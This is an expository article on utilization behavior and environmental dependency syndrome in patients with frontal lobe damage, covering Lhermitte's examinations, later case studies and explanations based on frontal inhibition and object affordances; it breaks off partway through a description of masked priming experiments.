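# Utilization behavior and environmental dependency syndrome after frontal lobe damage

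## What Lhermitte observed and how the behavior is tested

Utilization behavior is a neurological sign in which a person takes objects within reach and uses them in the normal way, although nobody has asked them to and nothing in the situation calls for it. The French neurologist François Lhermitte described it in the early 1980s in patients with frontal lobe damage. These patients often also copied the examiner's gestures, which Lhermitte named imitation behavior. He later placed both signs within a wider condition, environmental dependency syndrome, in which a whole situation, such as being in a lecture room or an apartment, determines what the patient does. Patients pour water, light candles and put on spectacles competently, and they see nothing strange in having done so.

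Lhermitte described the examination in *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983). He used ordinary objects, such as a carafe of water with a glass, or a box of matches with a candle. *Les phénomènes de dépendance à l'environnement* (Jarry, Le Gall and colleagues, 2017) describes how the examiner showed the objects, put them into the patient's hands and said nothing about what to do with them, even if the patient asked. In an example from *Frontal cortical lesions and their effect on the control of memory retrieval* (Chapados Noreau, 2014), a patient with utilization behavior pours water into the glass and drinks it. Given the matches, the patient lights one, though not necessarily in a hurry. When several matches fell out of the box, one patient tidied them away before lighting one. When Lhermitte asked why, one patient replied that the examiner had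 handed over the objects, surely so that the patient would take them and use them.

Lhermitte wrote in the 1983 paper that, for these patients, the presentation of objects "implies the order to grasp and use them." The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie (2007), in *The anarchic hand syndrome and utilization behavior*, retells an example from the same paper. The examiner puts a pair of glasses in front of a patient, who puts them on. The examiner then presents a second pair and a third, and the patient ends up wearing all three. Each act is correct on its own, but already wearing a pair does not stop the patient from adding the next.

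The examination follows a set order, beginning with a check for the grasp reflex, an automatic closing of the fingers on whatever touches the palm. Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014), in *Utilization Behavior*, quote Lhermitte's instructions for the part that relies on sight. The examiner moves objects about in the patient's field of vision, far enough from the hands that the patient has to make a large reaching movement to grasp them. Then, while the patient's hands are free, the examiner shows a useful object such as a glass and brings it within reach of one hand. Lhermitte reported the same result whether patients felt the objects, saw them, or both, so a reflex triggered by touching the palm could not explain the response when patients only saw the objects.

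Nearly a hundred people without brain damage had the same examination. According to Jarry and colleagues, none of them used the objects, and few made any comment. Afterwards they struggled to explain the examiner's conduct, and most guessed that it was some test of feeling in the palms. They also seldom asked what they were supposed to do. Secondary accounts disagree on this point, as Iaccarino and colleagues describe a question such as "what should I do?" as the expected healthy response. If Jarry and colleagues are right, asking was more typical of the patients, and an examiner should not take a question as a sign of health.

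Lhermitte then repeated the examination after telling the patient to stop using the objects. Most patients could repeat this instruction correctly but still used the objects.

This second round is stronger evidence than the reasons patients gave in the first. Someone handed a glass by a silent doctor might reasonably guess that the doctor wants them to use it, and a reason given after the act may be invented. Once the doctor has said not to use the object, the patient can no longer reasonably make that guess. Because patients recalled the instruction correctly, simple forgetting is also an unlikely cause. They may still not have had the instruction in mind when they reached for the object, since reciting an instruction when asked is easier than keeping it in mind while holding a box of matches.

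Patients refused some objects. Jarry and colleagues mention a make-up kit that a male patient would not use. Lhermitte concluded from such refusals that utilization behavior was a voluntary decision, and he also cited the plausible reasons patients offered. The refusals are good evidence against a reflex, because fingers that close by reflex would close on a lipstick too. They are weaker evidence for a decision in the full sense. A man who has never used make-up has no practiced routine for it, so the lipstick may simply not have triggered any action. Most later authors have called the behavior automatic, and Lhermitte's own summary describes the objects as "compelling" the patient, which is hard to reconcile with a free choice.

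Responses to the examination vary by degree. At the normal end, a person holds the objects and does nothing with them. Some patients hesitate and ask the examiner about the purpose before deciding whether to use the objects. Others start using them immediately. The most telling result is use that continues after an explicit order to stop. If a case report states only that the patient "showed utilization behavior", readers can't tell which of these responses the examiner saw or whether there was a second round.

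### Imitation of the examiner

Lhermitte examined imitation in a similar way in work published in 1984. As Jarry and colleagues describe the test, the examiner makes both meaningful gestures, such as a military salute or the sign of the cross, and meaningless ones, such as spreading the arms upward. They also make sounds and say whole sentences, including a remark about preferring winter to summer. The examiner keeps a blank face, answers no questions and avoids eye contact, which the patient could take as encouragement.

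Patients with imitation behavior copy what they see and hear. Their explanations resemble those given for using the carafe and the matches. One patient assumed that the examiner had made the gestures so that the patient would copy them. When Lhermitte pointed out that he had asked for nothing, the patient answered that it had seemed obvious. Here too, the examiner then tells the patient to stop. After a short distraction, the examiner makes new gestures. Most patients copied these as well, although they could still state the instruction correctly.

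Lhermitte tried the imitation test on more than 200 controls, from the age of two to over eighty, and none of them imitated. The children were mostly indifferent, and the adults said later that they had thought the examiner was a madman or a clown. The result for the youngest is a little surprising because small children readily copy adults at home, but the examiner's blank manner may have put them off. Lhermitte also distinguished imitation behavior from echopraxia and echolalia, the immediate echoing of another person's movements or words, which he considered far more compulsive and mechanical.

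### The patients and their lesions

The frontal lobes run from behind the forehead back to the strip of cortex that controls the muscles. Their underside, just above the eye sockets, is called the orbital surface. The supplementary motor area, which is involved in starting and withholding self-generated movement, lies on the inner surface, where the two halves of the brain face each other. The cingulate cortex is below it. The caudate nucleus and the thalamus, two masses of nerve cells closely connected to the frontal cortex, lie deeper in the brain. The parietal lobes, behind the frontal lobes, use sight and touch to guide the hand. Lhermitte explained utilization behavior by proposing that frontal damage releases parietal activity.

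In his 1983 paper, Lhermitte presented five cases as examples and attributed the behavior to damage on the left, the right or both sides. He suspected the orbital surface especially, and perhaps the head of the caudate nucleus. The evidence for such a precise location was weak. Chapados Noreau reexamined the five cases and found that the damage in all of them extended well beyond the frontal cortex. It involved the corpus callosum (the bridge of fibers between the two halves of the brain), the deep structures that include the caudate nucleus, and parts of the parietal and temporal lobes. Lhermitte admitted that he could not say precisely which frontal structures were responsible. His cases link the behavior to large lesions that include the frontal lobes, but they cannot show that damage to the frontal cortex alone is enough to cause it.

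Lhermitte's first description drew on experience with more than five cases. Cambier (1999), in *Loss of autonomy in humans*, reports that by 1981 this experience covered 40 patients with lesions in both frontal lobes and five with a lesion in one. Cambier adds that Lhermitte had never seen the behavior in normal subjects or in patients whose lesions spared the frontal lobes.

In 1986, Lhermitte, Pillon and Serdaru published their group study of 125 patients, *Human Autonomy and the Frontal Lobes, Part I*. By Cambier's count, 40 patients imitated the examiner but did not use objects, 35 did both, and 50 did neither and served as disease controls. In these figures, no patient used objects without also imitating. This fits the view, which Iaccarino and colleagues attribute to Lhermitte's group, that utilization behavior is a further stage of the decline that first produces imitation. The figures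 support that view only indirectly, because showing a progression would require following the same patients over time.

Lhermitte, Pillon and Serdaru found imitation, utilization behavior or both in 96 percent of their 29 patients with focal frontal lesions, meaning damage confined to a definite area. Utilization behavior appeared in 13 of the 29, or 45 percent. All 13 also imitated, and about 15 other patients imitated without using objects. The 96 percent figure is therefore the frequency of imitation, and quoting it as the frequency of utilization behavior more than doubles the study's result.

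The total of 75 affected patients out of 125 is not a measure of how common the signs are, because it depends on how many controls the researchers chose to include. Of the 35 patients with utilization behavior, only 13 were among the 29 with focal frontal lesions. Chapados Noreau notes that the others included ten people with Alzheimer's disease and two with damage to deep structures such as the thalamus and the caudate nucleus. By 1986, then, utilization behavior was no longer linked only to damage to the frontal lobes themselves. Later group studies have reported very different frequencies.

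### Testing without an implied request

Several researchers objected to Lhermitte's method because silently putting a glass into a patient's hand looks a lot like a request to use it. In his second round he told patients to stop, but this only partly addresses the objection, because by then they had already used the objects once while the examiner watched.

Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989), in *The origins of utilization behaviour*, tested for the behavior without having the examiner present objects to the patient. The examiner gives the patient an unrelated task, which may involve listening and speaking or require the eyes and hands. Objects that have nothing to do with the task lie to one side on the desk, and the examiner neither hands them over nor draws attention to them. An observer notes whether the patient picks them up and what the patient does with them. Use under these conditions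 is called incidental utilization. Shallice and colleagues contrasted it with an induced form, which appears only when the examiner follows Lhermitte's procedure and presents the objects directly.

In the incidental test, the examiner has already asked the patient to do something else. Using the objects means departing from what the examiner wants, so a wish to oblige explains the behavior much less well than it did when the examiner put a glass in the patient's hand. That explanation is still possible, because the objects are on an examiner's desk during an examination, and a patient could suppose that somebody put them there for a reason.

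Shallice and colleagues also graded the patient's actions in three classes, which Iaccarino and colleagues list as toying, complex toying and coherent activity. Toying is idle handling, such as turning an object over in the fingers. Complex toying is more elaborate but does not form a complete action. Coherent activity is a complete and recognizable use, such as pouring water and drinking it. These grades matter when comparing studies. Many healthy people play with a pen while they answer questions, so a researcher who counts toying as utilization will find more cases than one who counts only coherent activity. Chapados Noreau counted touching objects separately from using them.

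In the verbal generation procedure, which dates from 2010, the examiner tells the patient not to touch the test objects and asks for a step-by-step description of an everyday activity. While the patient is speaking, the examiner suddenly pulls away a cloth or curtain to reveal the objects. They are either unrelated to the activity or the ones it requires, such as paper and an envelope when the patient is explaining how to write and post a letter. The examiner watches whether the patient keeps talking or starts to carry out the activity.

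This design draws on embodied cognition, a family of theories on which thinking or speaking about an action engages some of the same machinery as performing it. The patient's own words should therefore partly prepare the action before the objects come into view, and Iaccarino and colleagues call the combined effect of the words and the sight of the objects a "double activation." The order not to touch addresses the objection about implied requests more directly than the incidental test does. But the verbal generation test is designed to push the patient toward the action, whereas the incidental test draws attention elsewhere. Positive results on the two tests are therefore not interchangeable, and a patient may well pass the incidental test and fail verbal generation without any change in the brain.

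### Signs that resemble it

Several other conditions can leave a patient holding an object. One is the grasp reflex, in which a touch on the palm makes the fingers close rigidly. Infants have this reflex, and it can return after brain damage. The patient holds the object but does not use it. Iaccarino and colleagues also propose that a patient who cannot stop manipulating an object during Lhermitte's procedure probably does not have utilization behavior. This is hard to reconcile with Lhermitte's second round, in which most patients kept using the objects after he told them not to. Rigid closing of the fingers is a more reliable way to tell the grasp reflex from utilization behavior, though the two can occur together.

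In groping, the hand follows an object the patient sees or feels, as if drawn by a magnet. Groping is identified by its repetitive, stereotyped movements, which serve no evident purpose, whereas a patient with utilization behavior carries out a sequence of actions that achieves a result, such as lighting a candle.

Older terminology blurs this boundary. Lhermitte described utilization behavior as an extension of bilateral manual grasping, which he also called magnetic apraxia. Iaccarino and colleagues treat that term as a synonym for the grasp reflex. *The Representation of Objects in Apraxia* (Canzano, Scandola and colleagues, 2016) lists magnetic apraxia among the limb apraxias, which are disorders of learned, skilled movement. In old case reports, the description of what the patient did is therefore a better guide than the label.

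Anarchic hand looks much more like utilization behavior from the outside. One hand carries out complex, well-aimed movements on nearby objects and sometimes works against the other hand. But patients describe the two conditions differently. Patients with an anarchic hand know that the hand is theirs but disown its actions, and they are typically annoyed that they cannot stop it. Pacherie quotes one who complained that the hand "has a mind of its own." Patients with utilization behavior show no surprise and say things like "I thought I had to do it." Many papers call anarchic hand "alien hand," although Della Sala and colleagues proposed keeping that term for people who feel that the hand does not belong to them.

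Even here the contrast is not complete. Pacherie mentions a patient with an anarchic left hand who gripped the examiner's fingers on request and then could not let go, however hard he tried, but released them at once when the examiner ordered him to. Pacherie takes this as a hint that anarchic hand may also involve some dependence on other people's cues.

Action disorganization syndrome is identified by errors in the steps of a task. A patient making coffee may take a spoonful of butter instead of coffee powder, or put the pot on the stove with no water in it. Someone with utilization behavior completes all the steps of a long action, such as measuring, fetching the hammer and hanging a picture, and the only thing wrong is that there was no reason to do it. Accounts differ on which actions are affected in action disorganization syndrome. Iaccarino and colleagues describe these patients as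 unable to complete even routine actions, whereas Canzano and colleagues describe habitual actions as intact and the difficulty as limited to actions that must be planned in advance for a particular goal. The two conditions may not be mutually exclusive, since one patient, F.K., has been described both in a study of action disorganization and as a case of utilization behavior.

Which patients count as showing utilization behavior depends on how strictly a researcher defines it. In 1981 Laplane and colleagues described a woman who used objects compulsively. After falling at the foot of her bed, she began to clean its bars with the sheets while still on the floor. Jarry and colleagues report that Lhermitte did not consider this utilization behavior, because his own patients acted without compulsion and could give a reason. Three decades later, Chapados Noreau included the case in a review of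 single cases of utilization behavior.

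## Dependence on rooms, roles and words

The object tests take place at a desk, where the examiner deliberately behaves oddly. In *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II*, Lhermitte (1986) looked for the same dependence in everyday places. He watched two patients, each with a focal lesion in one frontal lobe, in a doctor's office, a lecture room, a car, a garden and a gift shop, and on a visit to an apartment that offered various things to do. They behaved, he wrote, "as though implicit in the environment was an order" to respond to the situation. He had used almost the same words about objects three years earlier, but now the order seemed to come from the whole place, and he proposed the name environmental dependency syndrome.

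One scene took place in Lhermitte's own home. Iaccarino and colleagues report that he described the house to the patients as a museum, and that this was enough to make them stare at the furniture and comment on each picture. The furniture and pictures would have been in view anyway, so the patients were responding at least partly to his words, which told them they were in a place where people look at things and comment on them. In the object tests, the examiner makes no such remark.

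The museum scene is weaker evidence than the glass and the carafe. Healthy people left the objects alone in the object test, but healthy visitors do look at pictures, sit down in lecture rooms and browse in gift shops. A guest whose doctor calls his own house a museum may also take it as a joke, or as an invitation to admire the pictures, and go along with it. The 1986 study did not test healthy people in the same scenes, so it does not show how much a room influences someone with intact frontal lobes. Lhermitte, who knew what behavior he was looking for, judged for himself that these two patients responded too strongly.

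Both patients had lesions on one side only, so the healthy frontal lobe on the other side was apparently not enough to keep them independent.

Lhermitte called the condition a disorder of personal autonomy. Whether a healthy person sits down in a lecture room depends on why they went in, for example to hear a talk or to fetch a coat. In Lhermitte's view, these patients' behavior depended on the room instead. They could still do what people usually do in each place, but they had lost the independence to do something else there, or to do nothing.

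He was cautious about how far the idea went. He offered no physiological model of autonomy, and he noted that each patient's psychological traits affected the form its loss took. The second point fits a little awkwardly with the image of an order, because if patients carry out the order differently according to their character, part of the behavior still comes from them.

### Taking on a role

In 1992, Hoffmann and Bill published the case of a patient who had worked as a teacher. Moyamoya disease, which slowly narrows the arteries that feed the brain, had destroyed tissue in both his frontal lobes. As Iaccarino and colleagues retell the case, when his doctors brought him to a lecture room with a board and pens, he soon began to behave as the teacher and treated them as his pupils.

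Several cues are mixed together here. A board and pens can prompt writing, and the patient also showed utilization behavior, so writing on the board would have been another example of it. Treating the doctors as pupils goes beyond using objects, because it assigns a role to other people. But an audience is also a cue, and a man who wrongly believed he still had his old job would have behaved in much the same way. Taking him to a room with an audience but no board, or to a kitchen, would have helped to separate these explanations. Lhermitte had also used a lecture room six years earlier, so Hoffmann and Bill probably knew roughly what they might see.

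Conchiglia, Della Rocca and Grossi carried out a study in 2007 that was closer to an experiment. Their patient, A.D., was a 65-year-old politician and amateur actor. A cardiac arrest had cut off the oxygen to his brain and damaged the frontal and temporal lobes, mainly on the left. Jarrett (2007) recounts in *Brain damage turns man into human chameleon* that A.D. claimed to be a doctor when he was with doctors, a psychologist when he was with psychologists and a solicitor when he was at the solicitor's. He acted each role and gave a believable account of how he had come to have it.

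The researchers used actors to stage scenes for A.D. When an actor at a bar asked him for a cocktail, he took on the role of barman and said he was on a two-week trial and hoped for a permanent position. In the hospital kitchen he took on the role of head cook, with special meals to prepare for diabetic patients. He kept up each role until the situation changed. In the hospital laundry he took on no role.

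Unlike the patients in the object tests, A.D. touched nothing in the kitchen, Jarrett notes, so the sight of kitchen equipment evidently did not drive his behavior. He also differed from them in never imitating anyone. According to a passage from the paper quoted in *brain damage and the social chameleon* (2007), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, he did not copy the actors but took up a role of his own that suited the setting. Iaccarino and colleagues describe utilization behavior and imitation behavior as the core symptoms of environmental dependency syndrome. A.D. showed neither in these scenes, though he depended on his surroundings more dramatically than almost anyone else in the literature. Either the syndrome can occur without these symptoms, or A.D. had a different disorder.

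His memory makes the second possibility more likely. A.D. could not remember events since the cardiac arrest, and he had no insight into his own behavior. Mind Hacks attributes his changing identity to the memory loss. Conchiglia and colleagues preferred to explain it as a loss of frontal inhibition, which in their view normally keeps a person's identity constant. His account of a two-week trial sounds like confabulation, in which a patient sincerely invents an explanation to fill a gap in memory. A man who does not know why he is in a bar might well conclude that he works there when a stranger asks him for a cocktail. Amnesia can't be the whole explanation, because very few people with amnesia take on roles suggested by their surroundings. It is impossible to tell how much each problem contributed from one patient who had both.

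The laundry is the most informative of the three scenes because it shows that a workplace alone was not enough to make A.D. adopt a role. Conchiglia and colleagues thought that the job was unlikely to suit him, and they concluded that his roles had to match his personality or social standing. They came up with this explanation after the event, and it is weak because a barman on a two-week trial is hardly closer to a politician than a laundryman is. A.D. may simply have had little idea of what people do in a laundry, much as the man who refused Lhermitte's make-up kit may have had no routine for using it. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to test several more rooms, ranked beforehand for status and familiarity.

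In a more recent case, the patient took on a role without any story to go with it. *Environmental dependency syndrome (Lhermitte) after left frontal subcortical hemorrhage* (Adachi, Kasai and Imamura, 2018) describes an 80-year-old woman who entered a nursing home 60 days after a hemorrhage in her left frontal lobe. She spoke little. When she saw a window lock or a door, she tried to open it, which the researchers counted as utilization behavior. She also often behaved as if she worked there. Once, when several staff members were meeting around a table, she came over and sat down, nodded as they talked, and picked up the handouts.

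Unlike the scenes in the bar and the kitchen, the meeting was not staged for her, which is an advantage. But it was the people watching her who thought she was acting as a member of staff. Her answers to yes-or-no questions were vague, so she could hardly have told them who she thought she was. A patient who tries every door might also sit in a chair and pick up a handout just because they are there, without playing any role. Her nodding is harder to explain this way, although she may have been copying the others.

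In both men, the surroundings seem to have determined when a role began, while the man's past influenced which role he took or how well he played it. Most people in a lecture room are there to listen, but the former teacher took the lecturer's place, seemingly because he had taught. A.D. had been a politician but acted as a cook and a barman, so he was not returning to old jobs. His amateur acting may explain why he performed so fully, but not why he began performing in a hospital kitchen.

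Personal history probably also affects which cases are published. A patient with the same damage as A.D. but no taste for performance might just have stood in the bar looking lost, and his case would not have been written up. The published cases are therefore poor evidence of how often frontal damage leads to role-taking.

### Speaking in response to what is in view

Some patients respond to their surroundings by talking. In 1985, a year before Lhermitte named the syndrome, Assal described a 37-year-old woman who, according to Iaccarino and colleagues, read aloud all the written words around her, from cards to magazines. Assal's title presents her reading as an aspect of utilization behavior, which makes sense because she put printed words to their normal use without being asked. But literate adults generally cannot look at a familiar word without reading it, whereas they can easily look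 at a glass without drinking, so the abnormal part of her behavior was saying the words aloud.

*Forced hyperphasia and environmental dependency syndrome* (Tanaka, Albert and colleagues, 2000) describes an 84-year-old woman whose behavior did not depend on written words. She had an infarct, an area of tissue killed by a loss of blood supply, beneath the surface of the upper left frontal lobe. On admission she had a forced grasp reflex and imitated people to a striking degree. After two weeks the imitation had disappeared, but when other people were present, she now called out the names of objects in the room and described what the people were doing. If the doctor scratched his nose, she said, "The doctor is scratching his nose." She did this even though people asked her to stop.

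Two weeks earlier she might have copied the gesture by scratching her own nose. Other people's gestures still triggered a response, but now she described them instead. Describing is more complex than copying, since she had to recognize the gesture, identify who was making it and build a sentence. The change does not fit easily with the suggestion from Lhermitte's group that patients move from imitation to utilization as their condition gets worse, although she is only one patient.

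Tanaka and colleagues called her speech compulsive and involuntary, and regarded it as a fragment of environmental dependency syndrome. Lhermitte might have objected that his own patients acted without compulsion and could give reasons, as he had about Laplane's patient with the bed bars. A.D. fits that description, since he had a reason ready for every role, but the woman, who could not stop announcing what the doctor was doing, does not seem to.

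Other authors had already defined environmental dependency more loosely. *La dépendance à l'égard de l'environnement lors de lésions cérébrales* (1992), a French-language review, discussed compulsive reading, compulsive writing and echolalia together with imitation and utilization behavior, although Lhermitte had kept echolalia apart. It described some of these signs as especially interesting because they bear on free will and autonomy.

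### How far the term has spread

In 1995 Ghika and colleagues described responses driven by the environment in progressive supranuclear palsy, a degenerative disease that impairs balance and eye movements. Iaccarino and colleagues link the behavior in this disease to damaged pathways between the frontal lobes and the striatum, a group of deep structures that includes the caudate nucleus. Damage to the connections of the frontal lobes may therefore be enough to cause the behavior, which would fit Lhermitte's 1983 suspicion about the caudate nucleus. The disease is also easier to study in groups, because a specialist clinic can gather a group of people who have it, whereas strokes that produce a patient like the former teacher are rare.

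Lagarde, Valabrègue and colleagues (2013), in *The clinical and anatomical heterogeneity of environmental dependency phenomena*, did this with 39 patients, 21 with progressive supranuclear palsy and 18 with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia, a degenerative disease that first changes conduct and personality. They named grasping and imitation as the two main components of environmental dependency syndrome, whereas Iaccarino and colleagues name utilization and imitation. On either description, a patient can have the syndrome without responding to a room or a role, the behavior for which Lhermitte introduced the term.

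Hoffmann (2021), in *A New Environmental Dependency Syndrome Occurring With Frontotemporal Lobe Degeneration*, applies the term much more broadly. He proposes classifying imitation, utilization behavior and Lhermitte's syndrome as elementary forms. His more complex forms include A.D.'s role-taking and the naming aloud that Tanaka and colleagues described, but also Tourette's syndrome, obsessive-compulsive disorder and an exaggerated startle response. His own patient, a 59-year-old man with frontotemporal degeneration, saw the green of traffic lights spread into cones and parallel lines curl up like spaghetti. Hoffmann regards this as a visual variant of environmental dependency.

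This seems to go too far. The man misperceived the traffic light, but it did not prompt him to do anything. In the other cases, the patient produces a complete, well-formed response that fits something in the surroundings, although nobody asked for it or the situation did not warrant it. The patients differ in many other ways. A.D. left objects alone and talked fluently about his new job, while the woman in the nursing home handled whatever she saw and hardly spoke.

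The cases also differ in how strongly they show that the patient could not do otherwise. Tanaka and colleagues' patient carried on after people asked her to stop, and Lhermitte's object tests were persuasive because the behavior similarly persisted despite instructions. An equivalent test for role-taking would be to remind A.D., while he was behind the bar, that he was a politician, and then see whether he still made another cocktail when asked.

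## First explanation: actions released from frontal inhibition

Patients who repeat an instruction to stop and then pour the water anyway seem to know what the examiner wants but to be unable to inhibit the action. Lhermitte explained utilization behavior in this way, building on a model that the neurologist Derek Denny-Brown had published with Chambers in 1958. As Iaccarino and colleagues describe it, the model assumes a tendency to move toward things, which depends on the back of the brain, and an opposed tendency to draw away or hold still, which depends on the front. Ordinary behavior balances the two, so damage at the front leaves the tendency to approach unopposed.

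Lhermitte attributed the approach tendency to the parietal lobes. On his account, seeing or touching a glass triggers parietal activity that would move the hand toward it, healthy frontal lobes inhibit this activity, and a frontal lesion releases it. This explains why the patients use objects so competently, since the parts of the brain that control reaching, gripping and pouring still work and only the inhibition is lost. The account also implies that the parietal lobes must work fairly well, because a badly damaged lobe has little activity to release.

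### Two systems within the frontal lobe

In 1985 Goldberg proposed a different division, with both sides of the balance inside the frontal lobe. His medial system, on the inner surface, includes the supplementary motor area and the cingulate cortex and produces actions that start from a person's own intentions. His lateral system, on the outer surface, centers on the premotor cortex and produces responses to things in the surroundings. After damage to the medial system, the patient should therefore start fewer actions, and in severe cases neither move nor speak. Objects and other cues should also have more influence over whatever the patient still does.

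Della Sala (2005), in *The anarchic hand*, supports this division with an experiment by Mushiake and colleagues (1991), who trained monkeys to press buttons in a fixed order. In one condition lights showed the monkeys which button came next, and in the other they had to remember the order. The movements were identical, but cells in the supplementary motor area were more active when the monkeys worked from memory, and cells in the premotor cortex were more active when they followed the lights.

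Cells can be active during an action without being necessary for it, so lesion studies are a stronger test. *Human Medial Frontal Cortex Mediates Unconscious Inhibition of Voluntary Action* (Sumner, Nachev and colleagues, 2007) cites work on monkeys with damage involving the supplementary motor area. The monkeys had trouble starting movements themselves, but not when a signal cued each movement.

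This division could lead to utilization behavior through two mechanisms. The medial system might stop working, leaving the lateral system to control action without competition. Or the medial system might normally suppress the responses that objects trigger, so that damage to it releases them. The monkey studies fit the first mechanism and don't settle whether the second also operates, although "release from inhibition" strictly means the second.

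Much of the human evidence for the role of the medial frontal lobe comes from anarchic hand. An older theory attributed the condition to a cut through the corpus callosum, which would separate the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand, from the planning areas of the left hemisphere. But Della Sala points out that some right-handed patients have an anarchic right hand, which this theory can't explain. In *Right-sided anarchic (alien) hand*, Della Sala, Marchetti and Spinnler followed one such patient, G.C., over time. She had damage to the medial (inner) surface of the left frontal lobe and to the corpus callosum. They proposed that callosal damage alone causes a temporary form of the condition, which becomes chronic if the medial frontal lobe is also damaged. Della Sala and his colleagues later reviewed 39 detailed cases, and most had a lesion that reached the medial surface of the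 frontal lobe opposite the anarchic hand.

### The case of C.U.

If damage to one supplementary motor area gives a patient one anarchic hand, damage to both should affect both hands. A stroke rarely destroys both areas and little else, because each hemisphere normally has its own anterior cerebral artery. *Utilisation Behaviour Consequent to Bilateral SMA Softening* (Boccardi, Della Sala and colleagues, 2002) describes a man, C.U., who had no right anterior cerebral artery. Instead, three trunks arose from the left one, and each divided into a branch to each hemisphere. A blockage in the middle trunk, just before it divided, damaged both supplementary motor areas symmetrically but left the lateral premotor cortex, corpus callosum and cingulate gyri undamaged.

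This is close to an ideal experiment for Goldberg's model, since the stroke destroyed a central part of the medial system on both sides and spared the lateral system. C.U. developed severe utilization behavior. During testing he noticed an apple and a knife on a corner of the desk, peeled the apple and ate it. According to Della Sala, C.U. said that he had just finished eating, was hungry only "a bit," and thought the apple belonged to the examiner, but was eating it because it was there. On another occasion the experimenter put his wallet on the table while he adjusted the video camera. C.U. began taking out the cards and reading the details aloud, and he continued after agreeing that the wallet was not his.

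The wallet is better evidence than the apple and knife. Someone might take an apple beside a knife as an offer of food, but few people would think they were meant to empty a wallet left on a table.

Boccardi and colleagues proposed that utilization behavior amounts to a double anarchic hand. In their view, the supplementary motor areas modulate and inhibit actions, while the premotor cortices respond to triggers in the surroundings. Damage on one side leaves the opposite hand exposed to those triggers, and damage on both sides exposes the whole person. They argued that an imbalance within the frontal lobe explained the behavior of C.U. and the earlier patients better than the balance between the frontal and parietal lobes. Eslinger, in a 2002 article in the same journal, described this as a shift from frontal-parietal to intra-frontal mechanisms.

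The case also shows how specific the deficit can be. C.U. eventually showed no sign of frontal damage on psychological tests but still had utilization behavior, so a general decline in reasoning or planning would explain it poorly.

But C.U.'case is still compatible with parietal release. His lesion was in the frontal lobes, as Lhermitte's theory requires, and the premotor cortex works closely with parietal areas in guiding reach and grasp. The two accounts may describe different ends of the same pathway. C.U.'s case gives a much more precise location for the source of the inhibition.

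An obvious weakness of the comparison with anarchic hand is that C.U. did not disown what his hands did. Della Sala suggests that a patient with one intact medial system still has some access to his intentions and so notices when his hand acts against them, whereas C.U. had lost that access. This may be right, but it adds a claim about awareness to the explanation based on lost inhibition.

Goldberg's model also predicts that patients like C.U. should do unusually little when nothing in view prompts them. A patient whom Fukui and colleagues described in 1993 fits this prediction to some extent. Iaccarino and colleagues report that this patient had both utilization behavior and motor neglect, a failure to use a limb that is not paralyzed, and that damage to the right supplementary motor area probably caused the neglect. The match is uncertain because Fukui and colleagues called the behavior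 "manual grasping behavior," a label that other authors use for the grasp reflex.

### How objects prepare the hand

The release theory assumes that objects prompt actions in everyone and that most people suppress them. The first assumption can be tested in healthy people. The psychologist James Gibson used the word affordance for an action that an object invites by its shape and position, such as grasping a handle. In an experiment by Tucker and Ellis, volunteers pressed a key with the left or right hand to show whether a pictured object was upright or upside down. They were faster and more accurate when the object's handle pointed toward the hand they had to use, although its direction was irrelevant to the task.

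Affordances also alter the movement itself. In *A direct effect of perception on action when grasping a cup*, Rounis, van Polanen and Davare (2018) asked twelve volunteers to pick up a cup by its rim and move it while ignoring the handle. The finger and thumb opened to an average of 102.8 mm when the cup had no handle and 100.0 mm when a handle pointed toward the hand, perhaps because the handle prompted the narrower grip that suits it. A handle pointing away also reduced the opening, to 101.2 mm, which Rounis and colleagues had not expected. The volunteers had to grasp the handle to "drink" on other trials, so the narrower grip might have carried over from those. However, the grip used on the previous trial made no difference, which counts against a simple carry-over.

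The effect is under three millimeters, and nobody in the experiment compulsively grabbed the handle. In a patient with anarchic hands, the same kind of influence was strong enough to determine which hand moved. Riddoch and colleagues asked her to pick up a cup with the hand on its side of the table, whichever way the handle pointed. When the handle pointed toward the other hand, she often reached with the wrong one. She made fewer of these errors when she only had to point at the cup, or when lights replaced the cups, so the problem was specific to grasping objects.

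McBride, Sumner and colleagues (2013), in *Exaggerated object affordance and absent automatic inhibition in alien hand syndrome*, measured the effect more exactly. Their patient, SA, was a 72-year-old woman with corticobasal syndrome, a rare degenerative condition of the cortex and deeper brain structures. Her right hand grasped any object that came close. She insisted that she was not willing this, and she could not prevent it even with effort. Her left hand behaved normally, so the researchers could compare the two.

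SA held a pressure-sensitive cuff in each hand and looked at pictures of ten household objects. She squeezed with the left hand for a kitchen object, such as a saucepan, and with the right for a tool, such as a saw. The handle pointed left or right at random and was irrelevant to the task. Over 512 trials, her right hand responded 76 ms faster when the handle pointed toward it than when it pointed away. The same difference averaged 16 ms in healthy young people and 14 ms in healthy older people. Averaged over both of SA's hands, it was 39 ms, so her left hand showed almost no difference.

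SA's right hand was also slower, averaging 1,090 ms against 836 ms for the left, and slow responses can inflate such differences. When McBride and colleagues compared only responses of similar speed, roughly 800 to 1,000 ms, the right hand still showed the larger effect. The comparison with older people is less secure because the researchers excluded one healthy volunteer as an outlier, whose effect was 111 ms in the opposite direction. Including that person would put SA about 2 standard deviations above the older group's average instead of 2.8, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The exclusion does not affect the comparison between SA's two hands.

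SA squeezed with the wrong hand on only 10 of the 512 trials. Eight of these errors were made with the right hand, but the pictured objects rarely led her to go against the instruction, even when they affected her timing. Squeezing a cuff in response to a picture is very different from having a real saucepan within reach.

### Masked priming and automatic suppression

A larger affordance effect could mean that the object activates the action more strongly or that inhibition of the action is weaker. To separate these possibilities, researchers use masked priming, in which a stimulus that people do not consciously see starts a response. The timing of a later response shows whether the first one stayed active or was suppressed.

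In the version that SA performed, the prime was a pair of arrowheads that pointed left or right and appeared for 50 ms. A mask of random lines then replaced it for 100 ms and kept her from recognizing it. The target, a second pair of arrowheads, appeared either 20 or 150 ms after the mask began. SA had to squeeze with the hand on the side the target pointed to. The prime pointed the same way as the target on half of the trials and the opposite way on the other half.

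When the target comes soon after the prime, healthy people respond faster if the two match, because the prime has already begun to prepare the correct hand. After a longer gap, a matching prime slows them down instead. The usual explanation is that the motor system has by then suppressed the response that the prime started, and the person must overcome this suppression to make the same response to the target.

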